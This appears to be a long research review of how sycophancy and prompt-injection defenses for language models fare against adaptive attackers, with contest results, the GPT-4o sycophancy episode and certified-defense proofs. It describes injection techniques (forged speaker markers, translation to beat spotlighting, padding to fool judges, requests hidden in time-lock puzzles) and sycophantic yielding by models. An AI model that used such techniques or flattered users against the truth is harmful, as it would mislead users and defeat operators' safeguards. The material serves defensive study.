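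An attacker doesn't always need to learn from earlier replies to succeed. In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (Cai, 2026), attackers tried to make DeepSeek-Chat, again with no added fix, give false answers to 50 factual questions. They had up to eight attempts per question, each in a new conversation, so the model had no memory of having refused. An attacker that picked strategies at random succeeded on 48 questions, compared with 45 for one that diagnosed each failure and revised its approach.

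A difference of three questions out of 50 is too small to show that learning hurts, and both scores are too close to the maximum to show that it helps. Some of the successes are doubtful, because the attacker could redefine the question, for instance by asking for an answer under an invented classification. A language model that reviewed the successes classed 15 to 21% of them as following instructions, with no sign that the target model had adopted the false belief. A user who fails can open a new chat and try something else, so a fix has to withstand many first attempts as well as one long argument.

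### When the fix is a system prompt

An and colleagues measured how four styles of pressure affect whether models yield to a wrong answer, and they also varied the system prompt. One version told the model to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing, and the other told it to make the user feel satisfied and agreed with. The six models had no other protection, but the first prompt is much like a prompt-level fix, and the published coefficients show how well it held up under each style of pressure.

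Take Gemini 2.5 Pro and the style in which the user insists that only their own version of reality counts. The coefficient for the system prompt is 0.587, and the interaction between the prompt and this style is −0.537. With "off" coded as −1 and "on" as +1, the odds of yielding under the pleasing prompt, divided by the odds under the accurate one, are

style off: e^(2 × (0.587 + 0.537)) ≈ 9.5

style on: e^(2 × (0.587 − 0.537)) ≈ 1.1

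The pleasing prompt raised the odds of yielding more than ninefold without this style of pressure, but the choice of prompt made almost no difference with it. On GPT-5, the accurate prompt kept a nearly sixfold advantage under this style. These figures are averages over the other three styles, and each test was a single message built from a fixed template. Nobody had searched for a way around the accurate prompt, yet one stock style of pressure removed nearly all of its benefit on one of the six models.

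Kumarappan and Mujoo wrote and tested five system prompts that told Llama to resist claims from other models. The best one cut the rate of wrong answers by 65 percentage points against the form of attack it was written for, but by only 14 to 28 points against other variants, which were not optimized against the prompt. With no defense, simply moving the same arguments from a user's message to a tool's output raised the rate at which they misled Llama from 76% to 98%.

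Adding one more model that argued for the right answer worked better, with a drop of 54 to 73 points however the arguments were presented. This is useful for systems in which several models confer, but the dissenting model has to be right, and an attacker who controls the other models would have a strong reason to silence it.

### Gated steering of medical answers

The closest thing to a sustained test of a model with a hidden-state fix is *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026). Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues steered two models, MedGemma-1.5-4B and Gemma-3-12B, as they answered questions about a patient's hospital record, to try to make them stick to the record when a user contradicts it.

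They began with pairs of replies to the same question, one faithful to the record and one that gives in. For every attention head, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. They then tested the best candidates by removing them, and kept only heads whose removal reduced the unwanted behaviour. This check addresses the gap between predicting a behaviour and controlling it. Each remaining head gets a direction from the average output on bad replies to the average on good ones. The edit is

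h′ = h + α · s · ρ(t) · σ · v

where v is the direction, α the strength and σ the head's usual variation. The gate s is a number between 0 and 1 that a detector sets after reading the user's latest message. The factor ρ(t) fades the edit out after the first few words of the reply. A second set of heads, with its own detector, targets unsupported claims in the same way.

The test used 200 records that had played no part in building the fix. After the model's first answer, the user contradicted it in four messages of rising pressure:

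1. a flat contradiction
2. a claim to have checked the record
3. a claim to have checked it several times and to be certain
4. a claim that a doctor named in the record had confirmed the wrong value.

Each record had three versions of the sequence, which gave 600 conversations per model, each run with and without the fix. MedGemma held out longer with the fix in 551 conversations (a "rescue") and gave in sooner in 12 (a "harm"). Gemma had 487 rescues and 48 harms. In the rest, the model gave in at the same point with and without the fix, or never gave in at all.

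These large effects show that steering attention heads can work over several turns. But a conversation counts as a rescue whenever the steered model held out longer than the unsteered one, even if it gave in at the third message instead of the first. A smaller comparison on ten records suggests that the steered models usually held out to the end. Both gave the right answer in 80 to 100% of cases at each of five pressure levels, while the unsteered versions failed every time at the hardest level.

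Several large models, including Claude Sonnet 5, did equally well on those ten records without any fix. Sonnet 5 held firm every time, yet in the 25-turn conversations of Tang and colleagues it gave in on 74 of 100 false premises. The tasks differ, because a patient's record gives the model something definite to refer back to. Even so, a perfect score on a handful of scripted messages doesn't guarantee resistance to a longer argument that adapts.

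On ordinary questions, the two gates opened only 4% and 2% of the time, and the answers hardly changed. The researchers also checked whether steering made the models stubborn. In 100 cases, they planted a wrong earlier answer and had the user ask the model to check the record again. Gemma never rejected information that was in the record, and MedGemma rejected it twice. The gates were partly or almost fully open during these tests, so the result is some evidence that the edit itself is fairly specific. But the correct value was in the record and the user never named it, so the experiment did not test a user who correctly insists on a particular value, which is the case that revealed the weakness of Buchan's vector.

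The gate is the obvious target for someone who knows about the fix. On held-out messages, the detector for user pressure had an AUROC of 0.94 for MedGemma and 0.84 for Gemma. For Gemma, if one message with pressure is paired with one without, the detector scores the wrong one higher about one time in six. In all four scripts, the user openly demands that the model change its answer or confirm the wrong value, which makes the pressure easy to detect. A user could instead leave out the demand and mention the wrong value in passing, as though it were already settled. The scripts did not adapt to the gate's responses, so the 551 rescues don't show whether the fix would hold against such a user.

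### No user optimized against the fix

Across these studies, the tests with adaptive pressure had no fix to attack, and the tests with a fix used pressure written in advance.

| Study | Fix on the tested model | How the pressure was chosen | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | None | Adapts to each reply | Up to 25 turns |
| *Jagged Judges* | None | Scripts, or adapts to each reply | Up to 10 turns |
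| Cai | None | Random or revised after each failure | Up to 8 new conversations |
| An and colleagues | None, apart from a system prompt that favours accuracy | Fixed templates | 1 turn |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Defensive system prompts | Fixed variants | 1 turn |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Gated steering of attention heads | Fixed scripts | 4 turns of pressure |

As of early December 2026, researchers appear not to have published any test that optimizes a simulated user against a sycophancy fix, though prompt-injection defenses have faced attackers optimized against them since at least 2025. Researchers could run this test with existing technology by having a simulated user like the one in SPINE talk to a steered model. The simulated user would be a defense-aware attacker if it had a description of the fix and could reuse what worked in earlier conversations.

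### Consistency training as a comparison

Retraining is the main alternative to a fix at run time. Irpan and colleagues trained models to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as they would have responded without the cue. In one version, the model answers the clean question and is then trained to give the same answer when the user has suggested a wrong one. A second version trains the hidden states, instead of the words, to match those from the clean question. This trains the effect of the copying experiment into the weights, so the model no longer needs a clean copy of the question when it runs.

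| Model | Avoids the user's wrong answer, before training | After training on words | After training on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Scores on ordinary exam questions stayed the same or rose slightly for the two Gemma models and fell by 1 to 3 points for Gemini. Training on words was much more effective against jailbreaks. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the attack success rate on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the trained model also refused more harmless requests that look dangerous, and the share it answered on one set of these fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

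Like most tests of inference-time fixes, these were static, with no attacker adapting to the trained models. For sycophancy, the researchers inserted a wrong suggestion into multiple-choice questions, with no further argument from the user. For jailbreaks, they used fixed collections of attacks, only some of whose types had appeared in training. The models' low jailbreak rate is therefore comparable to the near-zero rates reported for other retrained defenses before Nasr and colleagues broke them.

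Consistency training also has a specificity problem, because it teaches the model to give the answer it would have given without the user's suggestion. When that answer is wrong and the suggestion is right, ignoring the suggestion preserves the mistake. Irpan and colleagues measured how often the models followed wrong suggestions and how accurate they were with no suggestion, but a model that had learned to disregard every suggestion, including correct ones, would score well on both.

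## Red-teaming contests and deployed products

Most of the attackers so far have been programs or simulated users that a research team designed. A public contest attracts outsiders with their own ideas and a reason to win. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant protected by several inference-time fixes.

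### A contest against defenses the attackers knew about

Each participant played an outside attacker who could send the assistant an email. A simulated user then asked for a summary of recent emails or for information on a topic. The attacker won if the assistant then sent a particular message to a particular address without the user requesting it. The attacker's email had to reach the model, escape detection and trigger the email tool with the right recipient and content.

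The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. It combined four inbox set-ups, two models (Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini) and five defenses, for a total of 40 challenges. The defenses were:

- spotlighting, with random delimiters and a random marker in place of spaces
- Prompt Shield, Microsoft's text classifier for injections
- a language model told to act as a judge and flag injections
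- TaskTracker, which compares a model's hidden states before and after it reads the emails, to detect whether its task has changed
- all of these together.

The organizers told participants how each defense worked but kept the system prompt, the exact delimiters and the tool's name secret. Participants couldn't read the assistant's replies and learned only which stages each email had passed, which is more than a real sender usually finds out.

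### Under 1% of emails, up to 60% of teams

Participants sent 370,724 emails in the first phase, and about 3,000 of them (less than 1%) succeeded. The success rate was far higher for teams than for individual emails. The middle column below shows the share of teams that beat each defense on GPT-4o-mini in the set-up where they also had to extract a figure from another email. The last column averages over all the set-ups and counts only teams that eventually succeeded.

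| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| Language-model judge | 32% | 506 |
| All together | 17% | – |

The figure of under 1% counts every failed draft, repeated emails (only 45% of the emails across both phases were distinct), and emails that people sent just to see how a detector would react. For an operator who wants to know whether a determined group will get in, the share of teams that did is more informative than the average number of attempts, which a few very persistent teams raise a lot. For the judge, the mean was 506 attempts, with a standard deviation of 948.

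The detectors stopped most working attacks, flagging about 21,400 (88%) of the roughly 24,400 emails that made the assistant send the message the attacker wanted. Many of the flagged emails were probably drafts that a team kept revising until one got through.

Combining the defenses causes more false alarms for ordinary users. When Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on 1,000 real business emails from the Enron archive, each detector alone flagged between 0 and 5.7% of them, but together they flagged 10%. The researchers consider that rate too high for a deployed system without further adjustment.

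### How the attackers changed course

The leading teams used a different method against each defense. One team translated its text into languages written without spaces to get past spotlighting, exploiting the weakness that Hines and colleagues had identified in datamarking. It surrounded its instruction with long threads of ordinary-looking correspondence to get past the judge, and disguised its request as part of the summarising task to get past TaskTracker. Several teams also forged the markers that separate speakers in a conversation.

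The organizers responded with a second phase in March and April 2025. They stripped those markers from the input, blocked close paraphrases of attacks that had worked, added defensive instructions and updated the detectors. They also had a language model rewrite the judge's prompt using the attacks that had fooled the judge. Participants switched to look-alike tags, deliberate misspellings and requests presented as a step to take after the summary. One team imitated the format of the judge's own verdicts.

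None of the 90,916 emails in the second phase got past the full set of defenses on GPT-4o-mini, though at least three teams got past the full set on Phi-3. This is one of the better results for inference-time fixes against attackers who knew about them. It suggests that several layers of defense, updated after a first round of attacks, can hold for about five weeks.

The organizers changed all the layers at once, so it is hard to tell which one was responsible for the improvement. The second phase also drew about a quarter as many emails as the first, and one of its leading teams joined with only six days left. Under its new prompt, the judge had to flag anything doubtful, which would tend to block more legitimate mail.

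The attacks seem to have become harder to catch for filters that read only text. The original text classifier caught 60% of the working attacks from the first phase and 43% of those from the second. The detection rate of TaskTracker running on a newer model rose from 88% to nearly 100%. Attackers may have learned to write emails that look normal but still change what the model is doing, and this change can be detected in the model's hidden states.

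The emails are also an unusually hard static test. GPT-5 had followed at most 0.2% of planted instructions on standard agent benchmarks, but 22.8% of the contest attacks that the researchers replayed. Meta SecAlign's rate rose from under 5% to 32%. Russinovich, a co-author of the contest paper, later replayed successful entries against CounterSteer.

### A larger contest, and a challenge nobody won

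Andy Zou and colleagues ran an even larger contest on AI agents. About 60,000 of its 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or roughly 3%, according to Abdelnabi and colleagues. The organizers added no external defenses, so the result reflects the models and their training. LLMail-Inject's success rate was under 1%, but its tasks and models were different too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of defenses.

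In a smaller, informal challenge that Willison describes, people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email agent, and all failed. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt included a short list of rules against acting on the content of emails. Nobody ran the same challenge without the rules, so we can't tell how much they helped. Willison thinks the developers' training against injection is having an effect, but he still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

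Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 support his caution and show that the same model can be much easier to hijack in one product than in another. According to the blog SuperAlign, attacks on an agent that operates a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Anthropic's added safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. When the agent was limited to coding with terminal tools, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, with or without the safeguards.

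### When thousands of attacks are the same attack

Companies often report how many attacks they have collected and trained on. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection makes a better defense. The study ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

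The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and attacked both resulting models with three methods they hadn't seen. The best method against the model trained on PISmith's larger collection succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the best method against the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

PISmith is a strong attacker by the usual measure, success rate. *PISmith* (2026) reports 95% on GPT-5-nano, where every static attack failed. He and colleagues think it most likely that PISmith and RL-Hammer each find a trick that works, such as telling the agent that its task is already finished, and repeat it across tasks in different words. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer satisfied its own by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

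To test this explanation, the researchers used a language model to describe how each attack worked, reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies, and scored how well those strategies accounted for attacks from another source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2 out of 1, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after early training. An attacker rewarded for using new strategies reached about 0.6, but it had an advantage because its reward came from the same kind of score.

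It is plausible that larger collections make worse defenses, but the evidence is thin. In the main comparison, 19 of 40 tasks were hijacked with the defense built from the larger collection, and 11 of 40 with the one built from the smaller collection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, rightly calls this a small test. If the two sets of results are independent, the difference is not statistically significant. The larger collection also did worse in two of the other three settings, but all three differences were only one or two tasks.

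Both retrained agents had probably still improved on the untrained Qwen3-4B. The researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already succeeded on them against the untrained model.

The finding is also a reason to be careful with LLMail-Inject's numbers. Its 208,095 distinct emails differ in wording but not necessarily in technique, and some teams used language models to mass-produce variants of an email that worked. As part of their evidence of variety, the organizers clustered the emails by the words they contain, but this could put two versions of one trick in different clusters. When they had a language model sort successful attacks from the second phase by technique, it found 12 families. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most earlier injection programs don't measure variety of technique.

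### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI tried to correct a sycophantic update to GPT-4o by giving the deployed model a new system prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence of events.

- Thursday, April 24 to Friday, April 25: OpenAI released the update.
- By Sunday, April 27: staff watching early use had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.
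- Late Sunday night: OpenAI changed the system prompt.
- Monday, April 28: OpenAI began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

The main advantage of the prompt was speed. The old model was ready to use, but OpenAI took a day to restore it to keep the service stable, and a stopgap that reduces harm during that day is worth having.

But the episode is weak evidence that such a fix lasts. OpenAI says it changed the prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, but gives no measurement of how well this worked. The new prompt was the only fix for less than a day before the company started removing the cause. No one is known to have attacked it, and users who liked the flattery had little time to find a way around it.

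The episode is more informative about testing. Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A company that judges sycophancy fixes by user ratings might reject an effective one, because users may rate a less sycophantic model lower.

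OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, describes tests in which the model holds long conversations with simulated users who respond to what it says. The conversations cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three. The tests check whether replies break OpenAI's safety policies, so a model could pass them and still abandon a correct answer when a user insists it is wrong.

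### What the developers' injection scores measure

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model related to Astra, withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Cross takes the second figure from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. Indirect attacks are prompt injections. In a direct attack, as the card uses the term, the user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or the company running the product.

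The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. The score is the share of individual queries the defending model withstood. Astra scored 99.79% on indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports GPT-5.6 Sol's result as a 3.77% attack success rate.

An average per query is a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts at GPT-6 Sol's rate and about 330 at Astra's. OpenAI uses a stricter rule in its tests of adaptive jailbreaks, where the model has to withstand every attempt within a given budget. The same rule would make the injection scores more useful.

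OpenAI also used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks, and extended the approach for Astra. Such training can clearly work against known techniques. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-Red found a way to forge the model's own reasoning, which succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement doesn't show how either model would handle a technique GPT-Red hasn't found.

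Astra did less well in a test that used attacks from outside the company. The security firm Gray Swan replayed 1,810 attacks from its red-teaming arena against Astra with safeguards on. Averaged over scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks were not adapted to Astra, so an attacker who studied it might succeed more often.

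OpenAI's most demanding published injection test targeted "dots", agents built on Astra that work continuously and read incoming email. The attacker, GPT-Red, received the agent's tools, task and confirmation policy (the written rules on when to ask the user before acting). It then repeatedly revised one email based on the agent's replies and tool calls. No attack succeeded in 100 such sequences, which totaled 2,638 attempts. This is a strong result against an attacker that knew about the defense, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% of sequences, and each sequence averaged only 26 attempts.

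Human testers then found problems in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policy and reports that this mitigated the problems in the scenarios it retested. This was a prompt-level fix, and retesting it on the cases that led to it comes close to a static test. The human testers' success also suggests that GPT-Red's score of zero was partly due to its own limits.

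A separate experiment tested a confirmation policy in simulated office work with ambiguous instructions but no planned injection. Adding the standard policy to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, because better training had left much less for the policy to prevent.

The table compares these results with Google's test of Gemini 4 Argon, in which teams of AI agents attacked the model without its external defenses.

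| System | Attack | What counts as one trial | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | One query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Replayed arena attacks | One scenario, 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Dots | GPT-Red, revising one email | One sequence, about 26 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 using a computer, safeguards on | Anthropic's tests | Up to 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Teams of AI agents | One scenario, 320 queries | 34% |

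The table can't rank the companies, because the tasks, attackers and budgets all differ. A developer that tests harder will also publish worse numbers.

### Failures that outsiders rarely see

No contest fully reproduces the conditions deployed products face, where attackers want money or data and choose their own methods. But almost nobody outside the company that runs a product can count the attempts. In 2025 Microsoft issued a security notice for EchoLeak, a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant. According to Cross, a crafted email could make the assistant leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything. The notice shows that the attack was possible, but calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many people tried it.

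A lack of reported failures is weak evidence that a fix works. Users may never notice that an assistant forwarded a document without telling them, and they may be pleased when a chatbot endorses their bad idea. Companies also have commercial, and sometimes security, reasons not to disclose failures.

Even with a complete record of a product's failures, an outsider could learn little about any single fix, because companies run several protections at once. OpenAI combines Astra's training with classifiers, monitoring, confirmation rules and, for some actions, a second model that reviews commands. If an attack fails, an outsider usually can't tell which of these stopped it, or whether it would still have failed without one of them.

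OpenAI acknowledges that dots launched with known vulnerabilities. It judged the risk acceptable because the attacks typically needed significant preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several channels. OpenAI has withheld the details, so nobody outside the company can check how much preparation an attacker would need, though withholding them is sensible while the vulnerabilities remain unfixed.

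## What can be proved

In each success reported so far, particular attackers tried for a limited time and failed. A stronger attacker may still succeed, as happened with most of the image defenses. A proof can rule out every attack within stated limits, even from an attacker who has the weights and the exact fix. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call defenses that have only been tested against particular attacks empirical, and those with such a proof certified.

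### A certificate for images

Their method, randomized smoothing, wraps an existing classifier. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose the top label comes up with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. Then no change to the image smaller than R can alter the result:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

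Here σ is the strength of the noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1.

Suppose a classifier labels a photo "dog" in 90% of noisy copies and "cat" in 10%, with σ = 0.5. Then R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker who changes the image by a distance of 0.5 can at worst reduce the share of "dog" to 61%, which is still a majority. At 0.64 the share could fall to 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds. A distance of 0.64 is enough to change each of 100 colour values by about 16 steps out of 255.

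The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so knowing the weights or the noise level doesn't help the attacker. The operator can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate has a very small chance of being wrong, which the operator chooses. The method is applied at inference time, but the underlying classifier has to do well on noisy images, which usually takes training.

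Cohen and colleagues report the following results on ImageNet. The middle column gives the share of images that the classifier provably labels correctly under any change up to the given size.

| Size of change | Provably correct | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These are small changes. Moving every colour value in a standard ImageNet photo by 8 steps, the usual limit in tests on CIFAR-10, adds up to a distance of about 12. Cohen and colleagues proved that no formula using only the two probabilities can guarantee a larger radius.

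### Certificates for text

Text has no equivalent of this distance. Inserting the single word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, and a request can be completely rewritten and still be just as harmful. A user trying to get past a refusal also has no need to hide the change, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*.

The erase-and-check procedure assumes a limit on the number of tokens the attacker adds. It uses a filter that labels requests as harmful or safe. To defend against text added at the end of a request, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit d. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt. When the attacker has added no more than d tokens, one of those versions is the original request, so a filter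 that recognizes the original as harmful will always catch the attack.

The certified detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests. On a standard collection of such requests, it was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small trained classifier. The classifier had trained on examples from the same collection, so the 100% probably overstates how well it detects harmful requests in general. With a limit of 20 tokens, 97% of safe prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with the classifier.

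The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For an attacked prompt of 100 tokens and a limit of 20 added tokens, it is roughly as follows.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | up to 2,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | more than 10²⁰ |

One of the faster versions checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and still detects over 90% of the prompts that a well-known gradient attack produced. But this version does not keep the guarantee, so its detection rate is an ordinary static result.

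A bigger weakness is that the certificate covers only additions to a request that the filter already recognizes as harmful. It doesn't apply when a user rewrites the whole request, for example by asking for the same dangerous instructions as a scene in a thriller. An operator also can't assume that a planted email contains fewer than 20 hostile tokens.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers changed tokens as well as added ones. Its method makes many copies of the user's text, randomly deletes parts of each, and combines the results. In a simplified version, each copy keeps 10 of 100 tokens and the program takes a majority vote. If the attacker has changed five tokens, 58% of copies contain none of them, so the result is safe whenever the vote was more lopsided than about 92 to 8. If the attacker has changed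 seven, over half the copies contain at least one, and even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the result. Keeping fewer tokens would allow more changes but leave the model less text to work with.

Cheng and colleagues also retrain the model to cope with the gaps, so their method is not purely an inference-time fix. They report that it cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of benign utility. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks, and the certificate covers only a bounded number of changed tokens.

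### When a prompt can bring a behavior back

Other proofs concern what fixes can't do. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that some prompt will bring back a bad behavior that training has made rare but not removed, if three premises hold.

1. The model's distribution over texts is a mixture of a badly behaved part, with weight α above zero, and a well-behaved part with the remaining weight.
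2. The two parts stay distinguishable. However much text the bad part has already produced, its next sentence favors the bad part over the good one by at least β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.
3. The bad part behaves badly after every possible prompt.

The attacker writes sentences typical of the bad part. Each one multiplies the odds in favor of that part by about e^β, much as each clue in a detective story shifts suspicion towards one person. The number of sentences needed is at most

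n = (1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

where ε is how close the model's average behavior score, on a scale from −1 to 1, has to come to the level that defines the bad part. With ln(1/α) = 20, the bad part starts with a weight of about one in 500 million. If β = 10 and ε = 0.1, then n is 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence. Both values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

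Two inference-time fixes add little protection in this framework. A protective system prompt lengthens the required attack roughly in proportion to the prompt's own length. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B, the default system prompt delayed the change in behavior by about one sentence. Generating n replies and choosing the best-behaved one lengthens the required attack by (ln n)/β sentences, which is 0.7 of a sentence for a thousand replies when β = 10. In a conversation, the user needs more text in total than in a single prompt, because each well-behaved reply from the model counts as evidence for the good part.

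The first premise is easy to satisfy, since softmax gives every text some probability. The third is much harder to satisfy. It fails if a model has learned to eventually stop and object after any number of bad sentences, because then no part of the model stays bad. The second can also fail, because the difference between the parts may fade as the text gets longer. A chat model may also learn to treat a user's sentences differently from its own, which would make bad text from the user weaker evidence about how the model should continue. The experiments can't settle these questions, because nobody knows how to extract the bad part of a real model, and the researchers instead used a copy they had fine-tuned to misbehave.

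### What steering gains and costs

That result covers models whose weights and hidden states nobody edits. The same group then studied activation steering in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024). The proofs use three premises about an edit of strength r:

1. The change it causes in the final hidden state has a length proportional to r, with a factor λ.
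2. The direction of that change separates good answers from bad ones, with a gap of at least Δ.
3. On questions unrelated to the behavior, the change is random with respect to right and wrong answers.

From the first two it follows that

odds of a good answer after steering ≥ e^(Δλr) × odds before steering

The theorem in the main text has twice this exponent, but the proof in the appendix supports only this version. The first and third premises limit the chance of answering an unrelated question correctly. If the chance was P₀ before steering, then in its tightest form the bound is

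chance after steering ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + c²r²/2)]

where c measures how much noise the edit adds. The table uses illustrative values: Δλ = 1, c = 0.5, a model that initially behaves well 25% of the time, and unrelated questions that it initially answers correctly 80% of the time.

| Strength r | Good behavior, at least | Unrelated questions right, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 80% |
| 1 | 48% | 78% |
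| 2.5 | 80% | 69% |
| 5 | 98% | 49% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 23% |

Good behavior at first rises roughly linearly with r, while the loss of usefulness grows with the square of r, so it is small at first. A moderate edit can therefore improve behavior with little loss of usefulness. In the group's experiments on Llama 2 13B, a strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the average behavior score from negative to positive, with a modest drop in performance on exam questions.

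They also conclude that a strong enough edit guarantees a good answer to any adversarial prompt. This claim matters most for durable protection, and it depends on the second premise holding for the prompt the attacker chooses. An attacker who knows about the defense would look for a prompt where the direction doesn't separate good answers from bad. The bland corrections that got past CounterSteer may be an example.

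An attacker can also use a prompt that favors the bad answer more strongly. If the prompt makes the bad answer e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times likelier than the good one, a strength of 10 in this example only makes the two equally likely, and at that strength the model gets at most 23% of unrelated questions right. The operator has to choose the strength before seeing the prompt. The guarantee also holds only if the final hidden state keeps changing as r grows. The researchers checked proportionality only for small edits, and many models rescale that state before choosing a token, which limits how far it can move.

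For sycophancy, the third premise is doubtful. Buchan's vector reduced agreement with true statements, so its effect on right answers was not random. When an edit pushes consistently against right answers, the loss can grow in proportion to r from the start, leaving no range of small edits that do little harm.

### Limits on filters

Filters avoid these drawbacks because they don't change the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter on prompts can work. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and encodes it in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to recover the puzzle, open it and carry out the request.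 A filter that has much less time than the model can't open the puzzle or distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter is weaker than the model, that there are many possible innocent prompts, and that the model decodes and obeys hidden requests. The last assumption is the least likely to hold for real models, because the researchers constructed a model for the purpose and concede that it may be contrived. They reply that attacks that once looked artificial later caused real losses, such as a 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a reason to treat the result as a warning, but it gives no estimate of how often a real filter will fail this way.

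The premise that the filter is weaker than the model is realistic for the small classifiers that companies put in front of large models. It doesn't hold when the model checks its own input, as in System 2 Attention. Ball and colleagues answer that someone would have to make such a filter trustworthy too. System 2 Attention has this problem, because the model that has to remove opinions from the input is the same one that defers to them.

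They prove a similar limit for filters on the model's *output*, even filters with more computing time than the model. The limit applies only where harm is hard to recognize, for instance when the filter has to decide whether a business plan will quietly harm some customers.

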